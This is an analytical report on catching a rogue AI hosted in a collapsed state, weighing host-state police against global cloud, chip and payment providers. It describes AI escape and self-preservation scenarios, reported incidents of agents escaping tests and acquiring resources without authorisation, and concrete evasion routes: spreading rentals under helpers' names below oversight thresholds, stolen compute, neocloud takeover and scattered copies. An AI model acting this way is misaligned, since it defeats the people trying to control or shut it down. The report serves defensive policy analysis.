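# Does catching a rogue AI depend on the state where it runs or on global cloud, chip and network companies?

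## What would have to be caught, and who could catch it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and every other human. Most writing on the subject concerns prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that very little of it deals with what people should do once prevention has failed. Part of that problem is geographical, because an AI runs on machines in some country, and countries differ enormously in whether anyone there could find the machines and switch them off. In a few places the police, the courts and the power company have mostly stopped working. It is unclear how much this would help a rogue AI, because a handful of companies in other countries sell most of the chips, computing, connections and payment services it would need.

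Suppose a civil war has left a town with no police or working courts, and with grid power for a few hours a day at most. In a warehouse there, a rogue AI runs on a few racks of servers powered by diesel generators and connected to the internet by satellite. The AI also rents computing from a cloud company abroad and pays half a dozen local people, who believe they work for a foreign firm, to refuel the generators, replace broken parts and sign for deliveries.

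The country around the town is the host state, where the AI's machines, helpers or physical activities are located. The cloud company, chip maker, satellite operator and payment firm are global providers, which sell their products and services in many countries. Each provider is subject to the law of its home state, which may be on another continent. Host-state capacity is the ability of the host state's police, courts, regulators and utilities to notice a threat and act on it, and in this town it is almost zero.

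Whether an AI counts as "rogue" depends on the definition. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. If a militia seized the warehouse and gave the AI its orders, the developer would have lost control, but the AI would not be rogue because the militia would control it. The hired helpers don't control the AI, since they only take instructions. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Gruetzemacher includes only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Applying that restriction to the town would assume an answer to something people might dispute, which is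 how costly it would be to regain control.

### The steps of catching

"Catching" a rogue AI bundles together several tasks, and different people are able to do them.

Somebody has to notice odd activity. This takes no legal power, and many people could do it: a cloud company whose customer behaves strangely, a payment firm that sees regular wages flowing into a town with no working businesses, a victim whose network the AI has entered, or a neighbour who wonders why a warehouse has its lights on all night. But the neighbour needs somebody to tell, and nobody in the town is responsible for taking such reports.

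Attributing the activity to a particular AI system, and to the machines it runs on, is harder because fraudsters and ordinary software produce much of the same traffic that a rogue AI would. The developer may recognise how its own model behaves, and a provider can tie traffic to an account. But if the account is in a human helper's name, it leads only to the helper. A local detective could bring him in and ask who hired him, while a company on another continent could do little more than email him.

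Next, someone has to locate the machines. This is easy for the computing the AI rents, because the cloud company owns the building. The warehouse is harder to find, because a network address is not a street address. A satellite operator may be able to narrow the search, but someone still has to go and find the warehouse in person.

Cut-off means ending an AI's access to computing, connectivity or money without necessarily destroying its copies. Providers are most effective at this step. The cloud company can close the account, the satellite operator can disable the dish and the payment firm can freeze the balance, all without entering the host state. They cannot shut down the generators, which a working police force could do within hours.

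Copies of a rogue AI may remain after a cut-off. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might split its trained parameters among many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once people are less vigilant. His scenario is hypothetical, and he concedes that an AI scattered this way would run slowly. A copy stored on a spare disk is simpler and more likely. A cloud company can erase copies on its own disks, but someone would have to go to a helper's home to remove one kept there.

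The last step is to verify that the AI is gone. A lack of activity is weak evidence, because a deleted AI and a dormant one look the same from outside. The cloud company can check its own machines and the police can check the warehouse, but neither can confirm alone that the AI is gone from both.

This sequence expands the one Gruetzemacher borrows from ordinary computer security: detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery. He distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely but may leave it in existence, from neutralisation, which removes it. He insists that people must finish neutralisation before they lift the containment measures, or the AI will be able to operate freely again. Much of the disagreement about collapsed states is over whether catching a rogue AI means containing it or neutralising it.

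### What an AI needs to keep running

Containment works by attacking what the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production (the factories that make replacement parts and machines) and power. He argues that an advanced AI needs all five to operate globally but can survive locally or regionally with only some of them.

The local half of the claim is best read as saying that a small subset is enough. Taken literally, it can't be quite right, since servers do nothing without electricity. In the town, the AI gets by with a miniature data centre, its own power and a network link, which it needs to act on the outside world but not to keep running. It has no robots, so the helpers do the physical work. It also has no factories, so it depends on imported hardware, and in isolation it can run only until the chips fail or the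 diesel runs out.

The same AI can therefore be hard to stop locally even if its global operations are easy to disrupt. Foreign companies could cut it off from the rest of the world while the warehouse kept running. Gruetzemacher notes that containment, short of emergency shutdowns of whole grids, assumes the AI survives on infrastructure that the authorities can access and control. He says someone has to check that assumption when the AI is working against its pursuers. In the town, there may be no authorities who could get that access.

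### How far AI systems have got

This question matters only if some AI could run a warehouse, pay a wage or keep out of sight. The best evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were willing to share. It investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or having agreed. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

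80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains why. To last for weeks, an agent would have to get a long chain of things right while cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring all tracked its activity. If anyone grew suspicious, it would then have to survive an investigation in which all these records had to be consistent with one another. The agents were poor at this. When a tester assembled 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for subverting one company's monitoring, the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The agents were also bad at making money. METR gave Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing over four runs.

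Only some of this would apply to an AI in the warehouse. It would still have bad judgement, and if it could not earn money it could not pay helpers for long, but there would be no company keeping logs and investigating. METR studied agents inside companies that own the machines, keep the records and have staff to read them. Its results are reassuring about an AI that rents its computing from an attentive company, but they are much weaker evidence about one running on servers whose owners aren't monitoring them.

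The results are also getting old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecast that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this sort could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Nobody has measured such an ability.

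There is no public record of an AI surviving outside human control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) says that AIs have broken into systems and broken out of confinement, but that none has fully escaped. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news account, describes the report *Sovereign Agents* by Ben Hayum of CNAS, a Washington think tank. It says that Hayum calls that summer's agents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that would pursue their own survival indefinitely, acquire computing, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. An agent might do this because somebody told it to survive, because its task never ends, or because it concludes that continuing to exist is the best way to get the task done. Hayum's nearest real example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have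 built an AI that could pay its own way and reproduce. He adds that agents had limited abilities then and have improved considerably since. The AI in the warehouse would be a sovereign agent in his sense, and is a possibility to prepare for.

### The case for the providers

No one seems to have argued either side of the question for collapsed states specifically. Both positions have to be pieced together from broader literatures, and the provider view draws most on a theory about economic power between states.

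Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that networks tend to grow around a few hubs that a great many members depend on. Newcomers tend to connect where most others already have, because a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Operators also save money by routing everything through a few centres. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, is one such hub. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, and most of the important ones ended up in rich industrial democracies, above all the United States.

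A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States used its position in finance when it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, with penalties that applied even to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States.

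In the town's case, watching corresponds to noticing and attributing, and denial corresponds to cut-off, so these two hub powers cover a good part of catching a rogue AI. The hubs for AI look at least as concentrated as those for money. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control even when the facilities are abroad. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, and how other countries worried chiefly that Washington held a "kill switch". A defender of the provider view can add that collapse makes the town more dependent on foreign suppliers, because it has no chip maker, no cloud company and perhaps no bank. Everything the AI uses must come in through a few of these suppliers,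 and no government will shelter it from them. Hayum's recommendations also fit the provider view. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, he wants new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems.

This is a serious argument, but Farrell and Newman acknowledge limits to the theory behind it. A state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. In finance, the United States and its allies had both, so they could monitor others and cut them off from the network. On the internet, Farrell and Newman found, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. Their theory also excludes goods that many suppliers sell and that can be delivered without a network, which might include second-hand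 chips.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of bargaining advantage, but nobody is bargaining with the AI in the warehouse. Sanctions aim to change a government's mind, and a government can give in long before its banks run out of money. With the AI, the providers can rely only on cutting off what it needs, and how well that works depends on how much it still needs from outside when they act.

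### The case for local authority

The opposing view fits in a sentence. Accounts can be closed from abroad, but buildings cannot be entered from abroad.

Its defenders can grant nearly everything in the last few paragraphs. Even if the providers act promptly and the AI loses its rented computing, its satellite link and its money, it still has its own servers in the warehouse. Its trained parameters are on their disks, and no company needs to renew anything for them to stay there. The helpers still have keys, and one of them can carry a disk across the border or buy a second dish in his cousin's name. Somebody would have to arrest him to stop him and question him to learn what he knows. Arrest and questioning are physical-world checks, which are ways of noticing or stopping something that require people or legal authority at the place itself. These checks are the first to go when the state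 collapses, and no provider sells a replacement for them.

On this view, the providers may never get to act, because they first need attribution, and the best clue may be in the town, in a delivery note or a helper's story. Cooperation between countries faces the same problem. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with an entrenched AI across borders will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. Coordination needs a counterpart who can act, and the host state has none. Foreign soldiers could enter the warehouse, so "cannot be entered" is too strong. But they would have to know which warehouse, and a government would have to decide that a suspicion about some servers justified an armed raid.

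Hayum's report also lends this side some support. According to Digi24, he warns that no mechanism could stop sovereign agents if they built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure. One warehouse is not enough to qualify, but it would be part of such infrastructure if there were others.

The two sides need not disagree about any fact in the story. Someone who cares about containment will say that an AI with no connection and no money does nothing but use electricity. Someone who cares about neutralisation will reply that the hardware still holds a copy of a dangerous system, which a satellite dish could put back online. Which side is right depends partly on whether an isolated AI can do harm or come back, and partly on how much of its computing the AI owns and how much it rents from a company that could be watching.

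## What can cloud companies see and switch off?

From the day a customer opens an account, a cloud company records who is paying and how much hardware is running, but very little about what the hardware is doing. Suppose the AI in the warehouse has one of its helpers open an account with a foreign cloud company and rent a server with eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

### From sign-up to suspension

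At sign-up the company collects a name, an email address, a phone number and a billing address, and it can see which network the connection comes from. It may also run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies the customer's identity before and during service, and ask for a passport or company papers. None of this reveals who is giving the instructions. The helper has a genuine passport and thinks he works for a foreign firm, so he would pass the check. The company might become suspicious if the details didn't fit together, for instance if a dozen accounts shared a phone number.

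The cloud company also sees which card or bank account pays the bill, its country of issue and whether the charges go through. The bank may know where the money came from, but the cloud company doesn't. If the card is stolen, the company gets a warning when the owner disputes a charge, but the owner may take weeks to notice. If an AI pays on time from an ordinary account, its payments give the company no reason to investigate.

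The company then assigns a machine and knows which building and rack it is in. It doesn't know what the customer will use the machine for, except what the customer tells it. Cloud companies often limit how many advanced chips a new customer can rent, and a request to raise the limit is one of the few occasions when an employee may examine the account. The company would probably phone a new customer who asked for five hundred chips at once, but probably not one who asked for eight.

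Once the server is running, it generates usage records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that providers already process these for billing, managing resources and tracking service agreements. They think providers could probably also use them to tell training from large-scale inference (running an already trained model) and to measure how much computing a customer uses. Providers can't see finer detail, such as what data a customer trains on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The same limit should apply to what a running model is working on. A rogue AI planning a break-in would produce much the same records as a shop's chatbot explaining the refund policy. Heavy use around the clock on a previously idle account might raise an alarm, but many honest customers use their accounts that way.

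If a rogue AI sent its questions to another company's model through a paid interface, that company could read them. A rogue AI that runs its own copy of a model on a rented machine avoids this.

Abuse reports fill some of the gap, because they concern what a customer does to other people. A hospital that finds somebody probing its network from a cloud address can complain to the cloud company, which can match the address and time to an account. Such complaints may be the most likely way for a company to learn that something is wrong with a paying customer. But they require the AI to attack from the company's servers and the victim to notice and report it. If the AI only planned there and sent its attacks through hijacked home computers, the complaints would go to other companies.

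Suspending an account takes minutes once somebody decides to do it. The company stops the machine, locks the account and keeps or wipes the disks. Wiping them removes a copy of the AI, but it also destroys the best evidence of which AI it was, so a careful company would keep an image of the disks offline. The company can't see whether the AI has another account elsewhere under a different helper's name.

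### Four roles for the companies

Heim and colleagues want to turn these everyday powers into duties. They propose four regulatory roles for "compute providers", their term for firms that make computing available for AI.

As securers, the companies would protect AI models from theft. Preventing anyone from copying a model out of its data centre also makes it harder for a rogue model to escape. As record keepers, they would hold files that link usage to real people and let investigators reconstruct an incident afterwards. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some broad properties of their work. As enforcers, they would restrict or end a customer's access to computing. The paper's examples include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which would cover a rogue AI that copies itself from machine to machine.

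Under this scheme, a company would in many cases give its records to the government only after it found a violation or received a warrant. Regulators might require reports in advance only for something like a large training run. Cloud companies would play a role similar to that of airlines, which verify who their passengers are and can refuse to let them board, and banks, which keep records and block illicit transfers. Heim and colleagues add that far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI than can run a bank, which should make supervision easier.

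### Too small to check

The scheme has a gap when it comes to rogue AI. It targets the few companies able to develop or deploy frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. It is meant for workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and it deliberately excludes individuals and small businesses. That scope is sensible if the worry is a careless developer, but a rogue AI has already been trained and needs only enough hardware to run.

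A rogue AI might need only one server to run. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, which leaves room for the memory it needs while working. Larger models may need several such servers. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, one server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

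Proposals to control training deal with much larger amounts of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for dangerous training runs and mentions thresholds of 10^25 operations for a single run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At full speed, the eight-chip server would therefore take about 40 years to reach the threshold for a single run. A cluster at the speed threshold would contain about 100,000 H100s.

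For now, the cost of running the server may be a better safeguard than the threshold. In METR's test, Opus 4.7 started with $5,000 and failed to increase it. At these prices, that sum would keep the server running for less than nine days.

If a rogue AI rented enough servers for thousands of copies from one company under one name, somebody would notice. Defenders of the provider view can add that an AI on a single server isn't much of a threat. But if the AI spread its rentals over many accounts, each company would see a modest customer. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the technical problems still to solve.

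Lowering the threshold would help a little, but a rule that covered everyone who rents eight chips would include university departments and small start-ups, and it would bring back the privacy problems that the narrow focus was meant to avoid. A company can't tell from a verified name that its customer's software is out of control, so the rule would mainly help after an incident, when investigators would have a name to start from.

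### Where the rented machines are

Geography gives stronger support to the view that catching a rogue AI depends on global companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market. Synergy Research counted 1,136 hyperscale data centres (the very large sites that such companies run), a figure cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), and put 54% of their total capacity in the United States.

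Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu looked for AI chips in nine leading public clouds with roughly 70% of the world market, according to their abstract (reposted by a Chinese site under the title *人工智能计算主权*). They asked how much AI computing each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres and which countries' companies supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the hardware to train AI.

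For a rogue AI, the relevant count is the 33 countries with AI chips for rent, since hardware too weak for training may still run a finished model. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out about 30% of the market. Even so, most countries have no such chips in the clouds counted. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on an earlier census, uses the term "Compute Desert" for countries without meaningful AI computing.

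A collapsed state is very likely to be in that desert. According to the same paper, AI infrastructure depends on energy supply, cooling and the condition of the grid. A town with a few hours of grid power a day can't meet these needs, so a cloud company has no reason to build there. Anyone in the town who wants to rent AI chips must therefore rent them abroad, usually in a country with working courts and reliable power.

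The rented part of the AI therefore runs outside the collapsed state. If the cloud company ignores a warning, police in the country where the data centre stands can visit it, although they may not have the legal power to order it to switch off a customer. The weakness of the town's government matters only for the helper who opened the account and for the machines in the warehouse, which no cloud company controls.

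### Stolen computing

An AI with no money could steal computing power. Criminals already get hold of cloud customers' passwords or access keys and use their accounts to run machines that mine cryptocurrency. AI agents have shown related behaviour. Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's hardware, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists acquiring resources without authorisation among the behaviours common to several incidents in 2026.

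If a rogue AI steals computing through an honest customer's cloud account, the customer gets the bill and may also notice the theft. A firm that normally spends $2,000 a month will question an invoice for $20,000. Customers are less likely to notice theft that is small relative to their normal use. For a start-up that rents a thousand chips, another eight would add less than 1% to the bill.

Cryptocurrency miners are probably easier to catch than a rogue AI would be. Mining software usually has to stay in contact with a pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares out the earnings, and security tools can look for those connections. A model running on a stolen server doesn't have to contact any address that would reveal it.

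The speed of detection matters because a 400-gigabyte model takes less than an hour to copy to another machine over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company that noticed the theft the next morning could still stop that server, which would be useful, but it could no longer assume that it had the only copy. Heim and colleagues argue that monitoring customers' workloads is technically feasible, but that doesn't show how long stolen machines run before anybody notices. Without a measurement of that time, it would be rash to assume that a cloud company would detect the theft before the model was copied.

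### Neoclouds and resellers

Everything so far assumes that a cloud company runs its own systems competently. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, doubts that this is true of neoclouds, the newer and usually smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In a 2026 post on X, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, he wrote that they "have limited cybersecurity" and predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

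Taking over a cloud company is much worse than cheating it. An intruder with administrator access could start machines that appear on no bill, alter the usage records and delete abuse reports. The company would lose most of its ability to notice and attribute the activity, and it might not realize this. Its staff could still go into the building and cut the power if someone outside the company convinced them to.

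Sutskever's warning is an expert's opinion, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists security failures from the few weeks before 30 November. Lightning AI, which hosts AI development, suffered a breach. Railway, which hosts software, lost users' access keys, and a breach at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. But the list also includes a breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One. A list of incidents also can't show that small companies fail more often than large ones.

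Some neoclouds are no longer small. CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Nebius has hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help protect its systems. The companies with the weakest defences are probably less prominent than these two.

Outside supervision of such companies can also be slow. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a firm, on 23 November 2026. The authorities knew from the start which company to investigate, but with a rogue AI they would first have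 to work that out.

Resellers can obscure who is using a data centre even when nobody has broken in. They buy capacity in bulk and rent it to their own customers, so the data centre's owner sees one large client. The reseller knows who the end customer claims to be, while the owner has the hardware records, and tracing activity to a customer requires combining the two. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns data-centre owners that an opaque arrangement with a reseller or broker can bring them under new American licensing rules.

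Some marketplaces do without a conventional cloud company. According to Delphi Digital's *Cloud Walls*, the crypto networks Akash, Aethir and Render pool spare chips from suppliers in 90 or more countries and allocate the work automatically. Delphi Digital writes for investors, so its report may not be a reliable guide to how much usable AI computing these networks provide. If the description is accurate, each supplier can unplug its own machine, but perhaps nobody has all the records that an ordinary cloud company would have.

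### What American law requires in late 2026

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that US regulation gives the government a useful way to manage AI risks because most cloud providers are in the United States.

The Commerce Department (2024) took up the idea in a proposed rule that would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep an account. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, explained that the duty would extend to the providers' foreign resellers and that the government could restrict malicious users' access. The identity check goes further than the frontier-only approach because it would cover a helper renting eight chips. The reporting duty is much narrower. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains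 that a provider would have to report transactions that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Merely running an AI on rented chips would not trigger this duty.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become a binding rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

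Congress has approached this through export controls. BIS had long held that renting out computing was not an export, so it lacked clear power over foreigners who used American chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticised the Senate's version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reported on 18 November that the bill still had not become law.

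Chinese companies had meanwhile used the gap. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. A customer can easily use chips that it couldn't bring home if a company elsewhere has them and is willing to provide access.

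BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the agency released an interim rule on 16 November and issued it on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world when the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in certain restricted countries. It is aimed primarily at China, but Katten's list of the other countries covered includes Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Libya, Yemen and Haiti. The rule therefore already covers several countries where a rogue AI might look for a weak host state.

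This is less useful than it sounds because a rogue AI could run many copies of itself and stay well below the threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts this to about 750 H100s, or about 94 of the servers in the example. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, which is fair from the standpoint of a company that trains large models.

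The rule's record-keeping may prove more useful than its threshold. BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control also covers access through intermediaries, so the records could help somebody trace an account back through a reseller. But the checks look for owners in the restricted countries, so they would miss an AI whose helper had registered a company elsewhere. They also don't test whether anybody controls the software a customer runs.

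The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law to do what it has now done by regulation. Congress may pass such a law through the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI Overwatch Act to that bill. The Act includes limits on Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips. The defence bill had not yet passed.

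## Can chips outside the big clouds be found or disabled?

The servers in the warehouse belong on paper to one of the AI's helpers, so no cloud company can switch them off. A foreign company or government would have to keep the chips from reaching the town, or find and disable them from a distance. A few firms tightly control the supply of new AI chips, but they have much less control over chips already sold, and a rogue AI needs very few of those.

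### Few makers, many chips

Nvidia designs the best-selling AI chips and pays other companies to make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how much the rest of the supply chain depends on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging technique used to join AI processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

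Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a supervised data centre, and could halt production altogether if tracking failed. They think nobody could secretly build a rival factory today, because the process is too complex and the plant would be too large. They assess only technical feasibility and leave open whether governments would agree to these measures.

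Halting chip production would not stop servers already installed in a warehouse. With electricity and cooling, a chip can run for years after it is sold, without its maker's permission.

New controls would still cover most of the world's AI computing fairly soon, because the industry is growing fast. *AI chips*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the doubling time for new computing capacity at nine months. If that pace continued and every chip sold from today had a tracking device, untracked chips would make up only about a quarter of all AI computing after 18 months. That would matter a great deal to a government worried about giant training runs, but much less to a rogue AI, which needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain share of the world's supply. The untracked chips would still exist, and their owners would be selling many of them second-hand.

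### Who owns the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI keeps its ownership totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the hardware's performance. The 20.2 million therefore seems to measure computing power, and the number of physical chips would be different.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. For a rogue AI, the number of servers matters more. At eight per server, a million would be enough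 for about 125,000 servers of the kind in the earlier example.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15% of the total. The figure is low partly because the project aimed to find large sites that could be confirmed from public sources, and a more thorough search would find more.

Customs records give a rougher picture of where the hardware went. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Collapsed states probably have almost none of it, but a few servers in a warehouse would be too small to show up in national shares.

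### What smuggling shows

The best evidence of how well sold chips are tracked comes from China. American export controls have barred Chinese buyers from the most advanced AI chips since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

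Epoch AI reached this number by estimating the flow of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method added up the alleged export cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

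The weakest part of the calculation is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates of the number of smuggled chips are of a similar size, but they provide less confirmation than they seem to. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk later built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI modelled its own grey-market estimate on CNAS's method, so any error by CNAS may have carried over to both.

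Large chip diversions do leave traces. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the United States later put on its Entity List, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar gap in trade data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

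Figures like these would not reveal a single server. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases includes a college student who dealt in six chips, and it mentions a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchasing contracts over about six months. It notes that small purchases inside large mixed orders are hard for American regulators to detect. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the Commerce Department's BIS, the agency responsible, has very few resources for tracking chips through a supply chain that crosses many countries.

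Investigators often learn of a deal long after the chips have gone. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender exposes his earlier sales. A rogue AI might buy only once, but its seller has probably sold to others. His records could eventually lead investigators to the town where the chips went, though the AI might have been running there for a year by then.

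For now, price may be a bigger obstacle than enforcement. In several of the alleged smuggling cases, the manufacturer's price works out to about $25,000 per H100, and Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times that. Eight smuggled chips would therefore cost $300,000 to $400,000, more than an AI earning as little as the one in METR's test could afford.

The trade with China also has rich buyers and established brokers, so the numbers are weak evidence of how many chips would reach a collapsed state. But they show that existing controls have let through tens of thousands of times more hardware than one AI needs.

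### How few chips an AI needs

The eight-chip server in the earlier example can hold a model much larger than 400 billion parameters if its operator stores the parameters less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, one trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. That leaves 140 of the server's 640 gigabytes for the text and intermediate results that the model handles while it works.

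One server can therefore hold a complete copy of a very large model. That copy can work on several tasks at once if the server has enough spare memory, so it could direct the helpers while looking for weaknesses in somebody's network. It would still be slower than a model running in a large data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Even the lowest threshold for monitoring hardware in any of them is 16 H100s, or two eight-chip servers.

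A large population of copies would be harder to hide. Running 1,250 full copies on separate servers would take 10,000 H100s, which would cost $250 million at the manufacturer's price and draw about 10 megawatts. If the AI put them all in one place, it would need a substantial power plant and a building that people could find in satellite images. If it divided them among hundreds of small sites, no single site would stand out, but it would need hundreds of deliveries and many more helpers, any of whom might reveal the operation.

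Control over large quantities of chips therefore works much better against a large population of copies than against a single one.

### What satellites can find

Satellites can observe a country without its government's permission, which makes them attractive for a state where nobody is in charge. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

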